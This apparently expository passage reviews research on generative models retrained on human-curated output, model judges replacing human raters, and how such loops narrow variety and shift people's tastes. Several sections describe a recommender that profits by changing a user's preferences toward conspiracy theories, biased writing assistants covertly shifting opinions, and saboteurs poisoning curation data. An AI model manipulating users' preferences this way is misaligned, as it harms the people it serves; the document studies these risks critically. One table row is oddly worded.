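Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, proved a general version for any number of items. People see K items at a time, and the chance that they pick item x is e^r(x) divided by the sum of e^r over all K items. This extends the Bradley-Terry model to larger sets. Retraining on the picks multiplies the share of item x by

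H(x) = the average of K e^r(x) / (e^r(x) + the sum of e^r over the other K − 1 items),

where the average is over the other items that people might see alongside it. For melody A, with K = 2, this gives 1.2 − 0.2p, as before.

The theorem is about the average of e^r over the generator's output. In each round this average rises by at least

((K − 1)/K) × Var(e^r) / e^r\*,

where r\* is the highest reward that the original generator can reach. Progress is therefore fast while some items are much more appealing than others, and it slows as the differences disappear. In the limit, the average reaches its maximum and the variance falls to zero. The title's claim that the loop optimises human preferences is correct in this sense, but by the same theorem, every item below the top level of reward disappears.

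When K is very large, t rounds of curation have the same effect as reinforcement learning with a KL penalty of strength 1/t, even though the generator is never given scores or rejected items. Ten rounds therefore match a penalty of 0.1, which led the generator to agree with users 98% of the time in the earlier sycophancy example.

This theorem describes a simplified model in which everyone's choices follow one fixed reward function, the supply of picks is unlimited, and each new generator reproduces the picks exactly. The loop also can't produce anything new, because retraining multiplies an item's share and a share of zero stays at zero. It converges to the best items that the original generator could make.

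Ferbach and colleagues also prove that if the developer mixes in reference data, the average of e^r stays above its level in the reference data, and the KL divergence from that data stays below a fixed limit. The limit on KL divergence applies only if picks from sets of K make up less than 1/K of the training data, so less than half for pairs and less than a quarter for sets of four. The example with half reference data is on this boundary, so the theorem gives no limit for it, although the calculation shows that it settles.

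The main experiments used CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 small pictures in ten classes such as airplanes, cats and trucks. In each round, the generator made 50,000 pictures, and a simulation with no human participants chose 2,500 of them for retraining. When the reward was a classifier's estimate that the picture showed an airplane, the output collapsed to airplanes within ten rounds.

In a second experiment, the reward was the classifier's confidence in its answer, whatever the answer was. This reward didn't favour any class directly, but the classes became more and more uneven because the classifier was more confident about some than others. People who always picked the clearest picture might similarly remove subjects that are hard to draw clearly. When real pictures made up two thirds of the training data, the classes stayed about even and the average reward rose before levelling off.

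### Picks from people with other aims

The theorem assumes that the people who choose have the same preferences as the generator's audience. Wei and Zhang (2025) drop this assumption in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* and let a fraction of the picks come from people who follow a different reward function. A company might pay for such picks to damage a competitor's product.

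In the melody example, suppose saboteurs always pick B when they can, while everyone else still picks A 60% of the time. Once the saboteurs supply more than a sixth of the picks, B wins most comparisons between the two and eventually takes over. People who pick at random do much less harm, because they slow A's rise but can't reverse it.

Wei and Zhang prove a general version of this. The average for ordinary users keeps rising as long as the covariance between e^r for the two reward functions, measured over the generator's current output, stays positive. If the covariance is negative, the average may fall or fluctuate.

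They tested this on CIFAR-10 with simulated users whose rewards ranged from 10 for airplanes down to 1 for trucks. After one round with honest choices, the average reward was 6.36. When the researchers changed 20% of the choices in ways designed to do damage, the average was between 5.47 and 5.65. Over further rounds, one of these methods led the generator to produce mostly pictures from the least popular classes, although the pictures looked about as good as before. Changing 20% of the choices at random did less harm, and the results varied considerably between runs.

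Real pictures didn't fix the problem, because they pulled the output back towards the mix of classes in CIFAR-10, which was not the mix the users preferred. Wei and Zhang also warn that a filter for suspicious picks could remove the honest choices of minorities, because a saboteur and a sincere listener with unusual taste have exactly the same effect in their equations.

### Generators that learn from each other

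Pictures from one generator often end up in another's training data. *When and How Human Curation Backfires* (Zhang, Wei and Zhang, 2026) studies two generators that train on a mixture of real data, their own output and each other's output, some of which people have curated. It proves that if both generators receive enough real data in every round, they converge to a single stable state.

More curation doesn't necessarily improve the stable state. In one worked example, extra picks push a text generator directly towards what its users like, but an image generator changes in response and pushes it back even more, so at the stable state the text generator is further from what its users like. This example is weaker than it looks because, with the paper's numbers, repeated retraining would never reach the stable state, since some deviations from it grow by a factor of about 1.6 each round.

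The paper's CIFAR-10 experiment is better evidence. One generator's simulated users preferred warm colours, and the other's preferred cool ones. Each generator trained on half real and half curated pictures. The researchers then gave the warm-colour generator 2,000 extra curated pictures per round. This raised its score when at most 30% of its generated data came from the other generator. In one setting with a larger share, it lowered the score because many of the extra pictures reflected the opposite taste. The extra pictures also reduced the share of real data from 50% to 40%, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of more curated data from the effect of a smaller share of real data.

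A developer who collects curated pictures from the web to train a new generator therefore needs to know who chose them, because those people may not share the tastes of the generator's users.

### Tastes that follow the generator

All these results treat people's tastes as fixed. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) lets tastes drift towards whatever the generator makes. Xueru Zhang of Ohio State University co-wrote this paper and the previous two, so the three are not independent checks on one another.

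Each item x has a list of features φ(x), scaled to length 1, and w is a list of how much people currently like each feature. The reward is the sum of the products of w and φ(x), and a number τ sets how strongly it affects people's choices. Two equations describe each round:

pₜ₊₁(x) = (1 − η) p_ref(x) + η pₜ(x) H(x)

wₜ₊₁ = (1 − β) wₜ + β × (average features of the new output).

The first is the earlier update, where picks make up a share η of the training data. In the second, tastes move a fraction β of the way towards the new output.

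Suppose melody A is in a major key and melody B is in a minor key, with τ = 2, β = 0.1, and no reference data. Listeners start with weights of 0.6 for major and 0.4 for minor, so they pick A over B about 60% of the time. If the output starts evenly split between the two melodies, then after ten rounds A makes up 94% of it, and listeners pick A over B 71% of the time. If their tastes were fixed, A would make up 89% of the output.

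A less popular melody can also win because it was common at the start. For example, listeners might at first prefer B 60% of the time, while 90% of the generator's output is A. If their tastes stayed fixed, the output would eventually become all B. But if their tastes drift towards what they hear, A's share falls only to 87% in three rounds. By then listeners have heard A so often that they slightly prefer it, and its share starts rising towards 100%.

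Wei and colleagues call this "winner lock-in". They prove that without reference data, the system can settle with any single item making up all the output and people's tastes matching it. The theorem on lock-in requires much more than an initial advantage, although the paper's summary suggests that any item with one will win. If the items have no features in common, the winner must already make up more than seven eighths of the output, and tastes must already be close to it. The melody example shows that lock-in can start from a weaker position, but not that it always will.

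For a system with reference data, they prove that a single resting point exists and that every starting point leads to it if

η(L_p + 2L_w) < 1, where L_p = 2e^(2τ)(2 + e^(2τ)) and L_w = 2τe^(4τ).

This condition is sufficient but extremely strict. Even when rewards barely affect choices, it requires picks to make up less than a sixth of the data. At τ = 2, the limit is about 0.003%. In the two-melody example, though, direct calculation shows that picks can make up two thirds of the data before a second resting point appears.

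In that calculation, if half the data is evenly split reference data, A's share ends at 50% rather than the 55% found with fixed tastes, and listeners end up liking the two melodies equally. The reference data keeps the output varied but doesn't preserve listeners' original tastes.

In the main CIFAR-10 runs, Wei and colleagues set τ = 5 and β = 0.01. When tastes initially favored airplanes and all the training data came from picks, airplanes rose from about 10% of the output to over 95% in 20 rounds. When tastes initially favored cats, cats took over in the same way. When 90% of the data was real pictures, the classes stayed close to even in both cases. The theorem doesn't cover these last runs because, at τ = 5, it applies only if picks make up no more than about one part in ten billion of the data.

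The runs are also a weak test of drifting tastes. With β = 0.01, tastes could move only about 18% of the way towards the generator's output in 20 rounds, and they fully favoured the winning class at the start, so fixed tastes would probably have produced much the same pictures. Wei and colleagues report that other values of β mainly changed how quickly tastes moved.

They also ran the loop on text, with GPT-2 as the generator and a classifier's estimates of the topic as the features. The data was AG News, 127,600 news texts about world affairs, sport, business, and science and technology. They report that these experiments also support the theory. The users were simulated here too, so neither set of experiments is evidence that real tastes drift.

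### Whether people really change

The best evidence that generated text can change what people think comes from writing assistants. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society, and gave some of them an assistant set up to argue for one side. According to Waldron (2023), in *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions*, people with a biased assistant were twice as likely to write a paragraph agreeing with it as people who wrote without one. They were also more likely to say afterwards that they held that opinion.

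Two later experiments, with 2,582 participants in total, gave similar results. In *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2024), people who saw biased suggestions while writing moved towards the assistant's position in a later survey. The study was published in *Science Advances* in March 2026, and its topics included the death penalty and standardised tests, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. Most participants hadn't noticed the influence. Neuroscience News' *AI Autocomplete Covertly Shifts Human Opinions* reports that telling people about the bias, before or after they wrote, didn't reduce the effect.

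*Reactive Writers* (2026) suggests how this happens, based on 19 interviews and 1,291 writing sessions. People often read and judged the assistant's suggestions before they had finished working out their own ideas, and then developed the suggested ideas. They felt in full control because they could always change the text.

These measurements come from real people, and the comparison with people who had no biased assistant makes a causal effect likely. But they cover opinions, not taste in music or pictures, and the researchers made the assistants biased on purpose. The surveys followed the writing task, so they don't show whether the change lasts for months.

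The evidence on taste is less direct. In experiments in 1968, Robert Zajonc found that people rated unfamiliar words and symbols more favourably the more often they had seen them. This fits Wei and colleagues' drift equation, but the equation leaves out boredom. People also get tired of songs they hear too often, which would push their tastes away from the generator's output.

Recommendation systems seem an obvious place to look for changes in people's tastes, since they choose much of what people see. The Twitter experiment by Milli, Carroll and colleagues can't show whether such changes occur, because it measured what users thought of the tweets the algorithm had selected and didn't test whether months of such tweets had changed what they liked.

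### Which preferences should count

If a system can change what people want, its developer has to decide which of their preferences it should satisfy. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) study this question in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, using a model in which a person has a different reward function for each state of mind and the system's actions can change that state.

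In one example, Bob dislikes conspiracy theories, but a recommendation system can make him love them by recommending them. The first recommendation earns a reward of −100, because he judges it by his original tastes, and each later one earns +100. A system that maximises total reward will therefore change his tastes if it plans at least three steps ahead.

Using only Bob's initial preferences doesn't solve the problem. If he already loves conspiracy theories when the developer measures his tastes, the system will work to keep him that way, even if he later starts to change his mind. Retraining the reward model may not help, because by then he may again say that he wants conspiracy theories. In an example Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man wants most of all to be a poet, but he would hate the life once he had it. A system that follows his initial wish makes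 him a poet and keeps him one, however unhappy he becomes.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible aims and find a serious problem with each.

| Preferences the system tries to satisfy | Main problem |
| --- | --- |
| Those the person has at each moment | It pays to make her easier to satisfy |
| Those she has at the end | Her earlier objections to being changed count for nothing |
| Those she has at the start | She may be locked into them, or suffer for an old wish |
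| Those she would have had without the system | The aim doesn't allow for improving on them, and influence can still pay |
| Those she has at each moment, provided the system doesn't change them | Often almost nothing is permitted |
| Those she has now, with no planning ahead | Influence that pays immediately, such as clickbait, remains |
| One set that the developer considers correct | The developer has to decide which set is correct |
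| All the sets she could come to have, with none worse off than without the system | Often only doing nothing qualifies |

Carroll and colleagues offer these small invented cases as proof that each aim can fail, not as estimates of how often it does. The cases also assume that the system knows the person's preferences at every stage, so even perfect data would not resolve the conflict between her earlier and later preferences.

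Carroll and colleagues point out that the same mathematics can describe good and bad influence. If the system introduced Bob to a difficult kind of music that he first disliked and later loved, the rewards could be identical to those in a case of manipulation, but many people would approve. To define the true preference as the one formed without manipulation, a developer must first decide which changes are legitimate, and can't determine that from people's reactions alone.

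A system that maximises Bob's future reward has an incentive to change his preferences. The curation loop doesn't plan ahead, but it can change people's preferences too. When the generator starts with 90% A, listeners who at first preferred B come to prefer A only because they hear so much of it. The last reactions the developer collects will then look like satisfaction.

### Keeping the loop open

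Reference data is the best-supported remedy for lost variety. Every theorem here that guarantees a stable mixture relies on it, and the CIFAR-10 experiments also support its use. It doesn't help if the wrong people are doing the picking, and it may shift tastes towards what it contains. It also has to come from outside the loop, which is becoming harder to ensure. Ferbach and colleagues cite earlier work that found generated images in LAION-5B, a large web dataset used to train image generators.

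A developer can also slow the loss of variety by asking people to choose from fewer items. After ten rounds with a fixed 60% preference, A's share is 89% when listeners choose from two melodies and about 98% when they choose from very many. But offering fewer items only delays the loss unless the developer also adds reference data.

Wei and colleagues propose choosing the reference data to protect particular kinds of items. They wanted frogs, horses, ships and trucks each to make up at least 8% of the output, and they assigned higher costs to collecting those pictures. The table shows the output after 20 rounds, starting from a preference for airplanes.

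| Reference data | Share of picks in training | Cost per round | Frogs | Horses | Ships | Trucks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All classes equally | 50% | 41,000 | 6.7% | 7.7% | 5.9% | 6.7% |
| All classes equally | 80% less than total reliance on picks (20%) | 65,600 | 11.2% | 11.3% | 9.7% | 10.5% |
| Chosen to protect the four classes | 67% | 44,043 | 8.4% | 11.3% | 8.8% | 9.2% |

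The chosen data met the target at about two thirds of the cost of the equal mixture that also met it. However, the developer has to name in advance what to protect, so a style of melody that nobody listed could still disappear.

Neither remedy shows whether people's tastes have changed, so the developer also needs to measure tastes outside the loop. Asking users whether the system has influenced them is unlikely to work, given how few participants noticed the biased suggestions. What users accept is also a poor measure of their tastes. In *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026), 1,501 British adults were asked to edit AI-written paragraphs about their political opinions until each one reflected their view. They edited only 23% of the paragraphs, mostly with minor changes. Some of the paragraphs may already have been accurate, but a developer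 who treated every accepted paragraph as the writer's own opinion would partly be measuring the opinions the model had written for them.

It is better to use a randomly chosen comparison group. The melody program's developer could randomly pick some listeners to hear only recordings from before the generator existed, and every few months ask both them and the program's users to compare the same new and old melodies. If the two groups' preferences start out alike and then diverge, the generator has probably changed its users' tastes. The comparison becomes less reliable if the listeners given only old recordings hear the generated melodies elsewhere. It also can't show whether the users have learned to appreciate something new or have just got used to it, so the developer would still have to ask them why they now prefer it.

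## How much of the human's part a model can take over

Asking listeners again every time the generator changes is slow and expensive, so developers look for substitutes. They can prompt a pretrained language model to rate melodies as people would. They can train a model on records that people created for other reasons, such as playlists or citations. Or they can have a model rate most of the melodies and send only selected ones to people.

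The information argument implies that whatever a system knows about people's tastes has to come from people at some point. The substitutes change how many people have to supply that information, when they supply it, and whether anyone has to ask them.

### Prompting a model to say what is interesting

Zhang, Lehman and colleagues (2023) made an early attempt in *OMNI*. They wanted a program to keep learning new skills in a simulated world with a huge number of possible tasks. At any given moment, most are too hard for the program. Many others are easy to learn but not worth learning, such as rearranging silverware in slightly different ways.

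To find tasks of suitable difficulty, OMNI uses an internal criterion called learning progress. The system regularly tests the program on each task and keeps two running averages of its success rate, one slower to react than the other. When the program starts to succeed at a task, the faster average rises above the slower one, and the gap between them is the learning progress. A gap in the other direction, which appears when the program is forgetting a task, also counts. The system gives more practice to tasks with large gaps. Like Schmidhuber's compression progress, this criterion favours whatever the system is getting better at, and it doesn't distinguish worthwhile skills from pointless ones.

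A language model supplies that judgement. Its prompt describes the simulated world, lists the tasks the program already does well and gives examples of choosing interesting tasks. The model then predicts which of the other tasks people would find interesting to learn next. The system multiplies the weight of every boring task by 0.001 and rescales the weights into probabilities. Suppose 15 interesting tasks and 90 boring ones all show the same learning progress. The interesting tasks would get 14% of the practice without the model and 99.4% with it.

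Zhang and colleagues used the same numbers of tasks in Crafter, a two-dimensional version of Minecraft. The interesting tasks included collecting wood and making a stone pickaxe, and the boring ones were repeats such as collecting seven pieces of wood. They added 1,023 tasks at which the program always failed. Their other main test used 1,364 tasks in BabyAI, a grid world in which the program follows instructions such as to go to a ball and then open a door. A task counted as learned if the program succeeded at it at least 20% of the time. The table gives medians over ten runs.

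| How the system chose tasks | Crafter, all tasks learned | Crafter, interesting tasks learned | BabyAI, tasks learned |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| At random | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Learning progress | 55 | 9 | 4 |
| Learning progress and the model's verdict | 82 | 14 | 8 |

The model's verdicts clearly helped, but the researchers had defined what was interesting. They picked 15 of Crafter's 22 original tasks, leaving out those related to survival, and wrote the boring tasks. They didn't ask anyone else which tasks were interesting. Replacing the language model with an oracle that gave perfect verdicts made almost no difference to the results, so the model could recognise the researchers' distinction, which was an easy one.

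*OMNI-EPIC* (Faldor, Cully and colleagues, 2024) extended the system so that language models also write the code for each simulated world and its reward. The system selects for interesting tasks in two steps. One model proposes a task that should be interesting and new, and another compares it with the most similar earlier tasks and discards it if it adds too little. In one training run, the second model rejected 1 of 23 tasks. When the researchers removed both steps, the system produced less diverse tasks.

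The paper's main measure of progress counts only interesting tasks, but a model decides which ones qualify, so the measure can't show whether people would agree. In a study with 50 people, participants agreed 72.7% of the time with the system's automatic verdicts on whether the simulated robot had completed a task. Those verdicts didn't cover whether the task was interesting.

### Checking the verdicts against people

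Mishra, Machino and colleagues (2025), in *A Matter of Interest*, compared people's and language models' ratings of how interesting mathematics problems are. They recruited 63 people online, most of whom had some college mathematics, and gave each of them ten problems taken or adapted from school competitions. Participants thought about each problem for at least a minute, then rated its interest from 0 to 100. Twelve models rated the same problems, usually 20 times each.

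The models' average ratings explained between 48% and 78% of the variation in people's average ratings. When the researchers split the participants into two random halves, one half's averages explained 72% of the variation in the other's. The best models therefore predicted the average about as well as another group of people would have.

The models were worse at reproducing the spread of opinion. For each problem, the researchers calculated how far a model's ratings would have to move, on average, to match the participants' ratings. The distance was 9.5 points between two halves of the participants and 12 to 22 points between a model and the participants. Pooling ratings from four models reduced it to about 9, and pools chosen using some of the problems did equally well on the rest. A developer who needs to know how much people disagree could therefore try asking several different models.

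The models also seemed to base their ratings on different things than people did. Participants' difficulty ratings explained, on average, 47% of the variation in their interest ratings, compared with 90% or more for models that reason at length before answering. A generator trained on such a model's interest ratings would probably learn to write harder problems, whether or not people found them more interesting.

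A self-running system has to judge its own products, and the results on this task were much weaker. Mishra and colleagues had three of the models write 90 problems, removed the invalid ones by hand and showed some of the rest to 30 new participants. The best model reached a correlation of only 0.34 with people's ratings, which could be due to chance. On the problems written by people, the correlations were between about 0.69 and 0.88. Mishra and colleagues suggest that the models' problems may be of a different kind, since the two sets formed separate clusters in a comparison of their texts.

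Reward models have the same weakness on unfamiliar items. Zhang and colleagues expected OMNI to have it too. They write that any model of what people find interesting will develop faults once a generator trains against it, and they propose correcting the model with human feedback as often as necessary.

High agreement can also mean very little. In *Visual Interestingness Decoded* (2025), people and models both called almost every image interesting, so they agreed on nearly all of them. A program that called every image interesting would have agreed with people about as often.

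### Constitutions and rubrics

A prompt that asks what people would find interesting relies on whatever standard the model picked up in pretraining. The developer can write the standard down instead. In 2022, Anthropic introduced Constitutional AI, which uses a written list of principles called a constitution. The model writes an answer, criticises it by one of the principles and rewrites it, and the developer trains the model on the rewritten answers. Next, the model compares pairs of answers by the same principles, and its choices replace human comparisons in training a preference model. In Anthropic's original experiments, the model made the comparisons for harmlessness, while people still made those for helpfulness.

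OpenTrain's *RLAIF vs RLHF*, an article from a data-labelling vendor, describes a constitution as compressed human intent. It adds that people still decide whether the trained system is better, and that Anthropic describes a mixture of human and AI feedback in its more recent documents. The vendor has an interest in making both points, but they seem right.

A rubric is a more specific version of the same idea, a list of criteria for one kind of item. A rubric for melodies might give up to five points each for a clear ending and for varying the theme. People can read a rubric and argue about it, which is much harder with the weights of a reward model. However, somebody has to choose the criteria and decide how much each one counts, and a dull melody could still get full marks.

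A written rule contributes more when it contains information the model doesn't already have. "Prefer melodies that listeners will enjoy" adds nothing about the listeners. "Our listeners are tired of waltzes" does, and the developer could have learned it only from listeners. A sentence like this can replace hundreds of comparisons if it's true, but a false one can spoil every score.

In recent comparisons, model judges agree well with people on narrow questions. *Operationalising Multi-Dimensional Evaluation for Conversational Agents* (2026) tested an automated evaluator against 12,980 records labelled by trained annotators. On tasks such as identifying a customer's intent, the evaluator's F1 score, a measure of accuracy on which 1 is perfect, was 0.93. Only one annotator labelled each record, so we don't know whether a second person would have matched those labels better than the evaluator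 did.

In *Beyond Interestingness* (2022), a model and two people scored a system that suggests questions to ask about a database. The model gave exactly the same score as one person 85.4% of the time and as the other 87.5%, while the two people matched each other 91.7% of the time. The gap was wider in how they ranked the results. The model's rank correlations with the two people were 0.74 and 0.80, and the people's correlation with each other was 0.94.

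*OPOR-Bench* (2025) tested a more subjective task, judging reports on public opinion about an event. Three experts wrote the criteria and scored the reports. GPT-4o scored them using the same criteria, and its scores correlated with the experts' at 0.69. The experts agreed less with one another about the reports' suggestions than about other parts, and the paper recommends keeping human oversight for such subjective parts. This fits the earlier finding that model judges do worse where people disagree.

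### Training on traces

Researchers reveal their tastes, without being asked, when they choose which papers to cite. In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) used those choices as the reactions to learn from. They formed 720,341 pairs from 2.1 million papers published through 2024. The two papers in each pair came from the same field and period, but one had significantly more citations. A language model called Scientific Judge read both titles and abstracts, reasoned in writing and picked one paper. Reinforcement learning rewarded it when it picked the paper with more citations.

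Each model saw every pair twice, with the order reversed the second time, and had to be right both times to score, so random guessing would get 25% and always picking the first paper would get 0%. The table gives accuracy in per cent for three of the models. The main test had 1,000 pairs, and the test on papers from 2025, after the training period, had 904.

| Model | Main test, before training | Main test, after | 2025 papers, before training | 2025 papers, after |
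| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 5.3 | 61.9 | 23.3 | 66.3 |
| Qwen3-4B | 58.1 | 77.3 | 64.7 | 80.9 |
| Qwen3-30B | 69.7 | 82.7 | 71.7 | 83.1 |

The smallest model's large improvement is partly an effect of the scoring. Its initial score of 5.3% was much worse than guessing, so it must often have changed its answer when the order changed, or given no usable answer. The larger models' gains are more informative, and they persisted on papers published after the original models' release, which those models can't have seen in pretraining. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Thinking got 81.6% on the main test without any of this training. The best of the trained models got about 11 more pairs right per 1,000, which could easily be chance, but it is probably much smaller and cheaper to run.

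Tong and colleagues then used the 4-billion-parameter judge as the reward for a second model, Scientific Thinker, which reads a paper and proposes a follow-up idea. For each paper, Thinker wrote a group of G ideas, and the judge compared every idea with every other. The reward for an idea was its share of wins,

r = (number of wins) / (G − 1).

This avoids having to give a single idea a score out of ten, which is hard even for people.

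Three other language models evaluated the ideas by voting on which of two had more potential impact. The larger trained Thinker beat its untrained version 81.5% of the time, and 83.0% of the time when the starting papers came from after the training period. But another comparison suggests that citations contributed less than half of the gain. When the researchers trained the Thinker using the judge from before its citation training as the reward, it still won 73.0% of the time. By that measure, about 23 of the 31.5 percentage points above an even split came without any citation data.

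Tong and colleagues acknowledge that no scientist judged the ideas and nobody carried them out. Language models may prefer the same style of proposal, so Thinker could have learned to write proposals that other models like. The experiment therefore gives much better evidence that a model can predict citations than that it can come up with good ideas.

### Whether citations measure taste

Tong and colleagues define scientific taste as the ability to judge and propose ideas with high potential impact, and impact as the expected total number of citations. These definitions assume that citations measure taste. It would be more useful to ask how well citations track what scientists value.

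Some results are encouraging. After training on citations, the 30-billion-parameter model picked the paper with better peer-review scores 88.5% of the time, up from 76.8%, and the paper that got more attention online 86.3% of the time, up from 78.1%. Gains of 8 to 12 points remained when the researchers compared papers linked to the same academic or papers on very similar topics, so the model doesn't depend only on famous names or fashionable subjects. A version trained only on computer science papers also got better at judging mathematics and physics papers.

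Citations still have the same problem as viewing time. They record what researchers do, and researchers cite papers for many reasons. A widely used dataset can collect thousands of citations from people who find it dull, and a paper with a well-known mistake can collect them from critics. A mathematician may admire a proof for years without needing to cite it. Papers from 2025 have also had little time to collect citations, so the test on them measures early attention. Tong and colleagues recognise that impact can be delayed and suggest modelling how citations grow over time.

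### Theorems that mathematicians single out

A citation shows that someone used a paper, but mathematicians give more direct evidence of what they value when they call a theorem a main result or put it on a list of great theorems. *What makes a theorem interesting?* (Gangloff, 2026) studies such choices in Mathlib, a large library of theorems with computer-checked proofs.

Gangloff used three kinds of choice. Contributors marked 3,205 theorems as main results in the library's documentation, curators put theorems on four lists, and 1,684 theorems had names in the documentation, such as Fermat's little theorem. For each theorem, a program measured features such as the length of the statement and proof, the length of the chain of earlier results the proof relies on, and the number of subfields those results come from. Logistic regression, the method that also fits Bradley-Terry scores, found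 the feature weights that best predicted each kind of choice. For comparison, a language model, Qwen2.5-32B, rated how significant mathematicians would consider each theorem.

The table shows how often each method ranked a chosen theorem above an unchosen one from the same subfield. Guessing gets 0.5.

| Method | Marked as main results | On curated lists | Named |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Best single feature | 0.725 | 0.715 | 0.708 |
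| All features | 0.783 | 0.833 | 0.830 |
| Language model, shown the statement | 0.759 | 0.814 | 0.767 |
| Features and language model together | 0.813 | 0.871 | 0.844 |

The features did slightly better than the language model, and the combination did best. This comparison favours the features because some of them measure the proof, which the model didn't see. When Gangloff showed the model the proof too, its score rose by 0.03 to 0.05, and it roughly matched the features on main results and beat them on curated lists. Adding the features to the model that saw the proof still raised its score by 0.014 to 0.041. Gangloff attributes the model's lead on lists to its knowledge of the canon, the results that teachers and surveys treat as landmarks. The model was from 2024, so a current one might benefit less from the features.

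Knowing how often later proofs used a theorem did not improve the prediction, so a system could estimate a new theorem's interest as soon as it has a proof. For definitions, later use was the best guide to which ones contributors would mark as important (0.677). The definitions' features predicted this poorly (0.609), and the language model did worse (0.549). To judge a new definition, a system may therefore have to wait and see whether anybody finds it useful.

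### How much of the standard is shared

Gangloff also asked whether the three kinds of choice reflect one standard or several. He fitted one set of weights to all three together and calculated how much of each group's predictable signal it kept. For main results, the shared weights reached 0.758 and the group's own weights 0.783. Subtracting the 0.5 that guessing would get, the share is

(0.758 − 0.5) / (0.783 − 0.5) ≈ 91%.

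It was 99% for curated lists and 98% for named theorems.

The figures of 91% to 99% cover only the part of people's choices that the features can predict, and they describe groups, whose members' differences largely average out. They don't mean that mathematicians agree that often. The three sets of chosen theorems hardly overlap, but the groups share a general preference for results with deep proofs that are long compared with their statements and draw on several subfields.

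Two further tests make a shared standard more plausible. Fitting separate weights for algebra, probability and other subfields gave no improvement, though this left less data for each fit. Weights fitted to Mathlib were also almost as good as weights fitted to Metamath, another library, at predicting which Metamath theorems are on a well-known list of a hundred. Individual authors had their own tastes, which stayed stable from one half of their papers to the other, but the differences were small.

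The method works best in a formal library. In about 20,000 ordinary mathematics papers, where programs can't easily trace what a proof depends on, the language model was better than the features at predicting which results authors would state in their introductions. The features were also poor at choosing between close variants, which a program that produces hundreds of similar conjectures would need to do. Gangloff tested this by having a model write duller versions of real theorems. Without features that gave away the answer, the method ranked the real theorem first in only 33% of groups, compared with 21% for guessing.

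### Sending only some items to people

A mixed scheme uses a model for the easy judgements and people for the rest. Its success therefore depends on finding where the model is likely to be wrong, as CARE's did in mathematics.

*RLTHF* (Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar idea to preferences. A general language model first labels every pair of answers, following written instructions and a few examples. The developer trains a reward model on these labels, then subtracts the reward model's score for the answer the language model rejected from its score for the one the language model preferred. A large positive gap means the label fits the overall pattern, while a gap near or below zero means the label is doubtful.

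Suppose the language model usually labels the faster melody as better, but in one pair it chose the slower one. The reward model has learned the usual pattern, so it will score the chosen melody below the rejected one, making the gap negative. If the gap is strongly negative, RLTHF reverses the label without human review. People label the pairs that are doubtful but less extreme. The developer then trains a new reward model on the human labels and the most reliable model labels, and repeats the process.

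Xu and colleagues tested this on HH-RLHF and a dataset of summaries, and report that it matched the quality of full human labelling with 6% to 7% of the human effort. Generators trained on the resulting data did better than those trained on human labels alone. This is possible because human labels contain errors too, and the procedure favours labels that fit a consistent pattern. For a dataset of 100,000 comparisons, people would label 6,000 to 7,000, although these would be harder than average and probably take longer.

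A shared mistake is much harder for this method to find. If the language model wrongly prefers long answers everywhere, the reward model learns that preference too, and the mistaken labels look reliable. To guard against this, people check some of the apparently easy pairs, less than 0.1% of the data. With 100,000 pairs, that is at most 100 checks. If each person is right 89% of the time, as in the earlier calculation, they would mistakenly reject about 11 of 100 correct labels. If 5% of the labels were wrong, they would reject about 15 of 100. That difference could be due to chance, so the check would not reveal a moderate bias in the language model, though it would reveal a severe one.

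To decide which pairs people should label, Miranda, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Hybrid Preferences*, trained a model to predict how good a reward model would be if it were trained on a given mixture of human and model labels. They then picked the mixture with the best prediction. On MultiPref, which has both kinds of label for about 10,000 pairs, the chosen mixture gave better reward models than either kind of label alone. The method also worked in simulations on three other datasets. Miranda and colleagues report that the prompts that benefit from human labels include those with moderate safety concerns or moderately complex intentions. Difficulty alone is therefore not a good rule for deciding what to send to people.

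Neither scheme deals much with pairs on which people truly differ. Sending such a pair to one person settles the label but hides the disagreement. To record the disagreement, the developer would have to send the pair to several people and keep all their answers.

### The work that is left

Models can already do most of the routine labelling when the items are familiar and people broadly agree. People are still needed to supply new information when tastes or products change. A model judge whose training data ended in 2025 has no record of how listeners reacted to a style that appeared in 2026, so people have to hear the new melodies and react to them. The models in Mishra and colleagues' study also did badly on problems that other models had written.

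People also have to audit the judge, but this may take little work. If a judge agrees with people about 80% of the time, roughly 700 randomly chosen comparisons are enough to estimate that rate to within 3 percentage points, whether the judge has scored ten thousand melodies or ten million. The developer needs more comparisons to get a separate estimate for each style or group of listeners, and the audit goes out of date when the generator changes.

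The third job is deciding what the judge should reward. A developer can train it on citations, peer reviews or lists of great theorems, each of which records what some group of people valued. But the developer can't tell from the data which group the system should serve. Gangloff suggests starting from the shared standard and adjusting it for a particular community or person, which someone still has to choose.

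All three jobs could plausibly shrink. People leave new traces every day without being asked, so a system that keeps reading those traces could keep up with changing tastes. Gangloff's language model did slightly better on papers posted after its release than on older ones, which suggests that its judgement doesn't go out of date quickly. Stronger models can take over some of the checking. *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) sends cases where a reward model's score is uncertain to a stronger language model instead of a person. A model could also draft the constitution or rubric and predict which version most people would accept, so that people only have to approve it.

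How much a model can take over depends partly on whether the traces it learns from still come from people. If language models write more of the papers and choose more of the citations, a judge trained on citations will increasingly learn from other models. Using models as auditors has a related weakness, because they can share the same mistakes. Gangloff's two language models came from different companies but agreed closely with each other, so a second model's approval adds less evidence than an independent person's would.

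Choosing the standard is harder to hand over to a model, even one that predicts people perfectly. Predicting what each group of listeners wants doesn't determine which group should come first when they disagree. If the melody program's developer lets a model write the rubric, the developer has still chosen to accept that model's standard for a good melody, and is still the person listeners should complain to.
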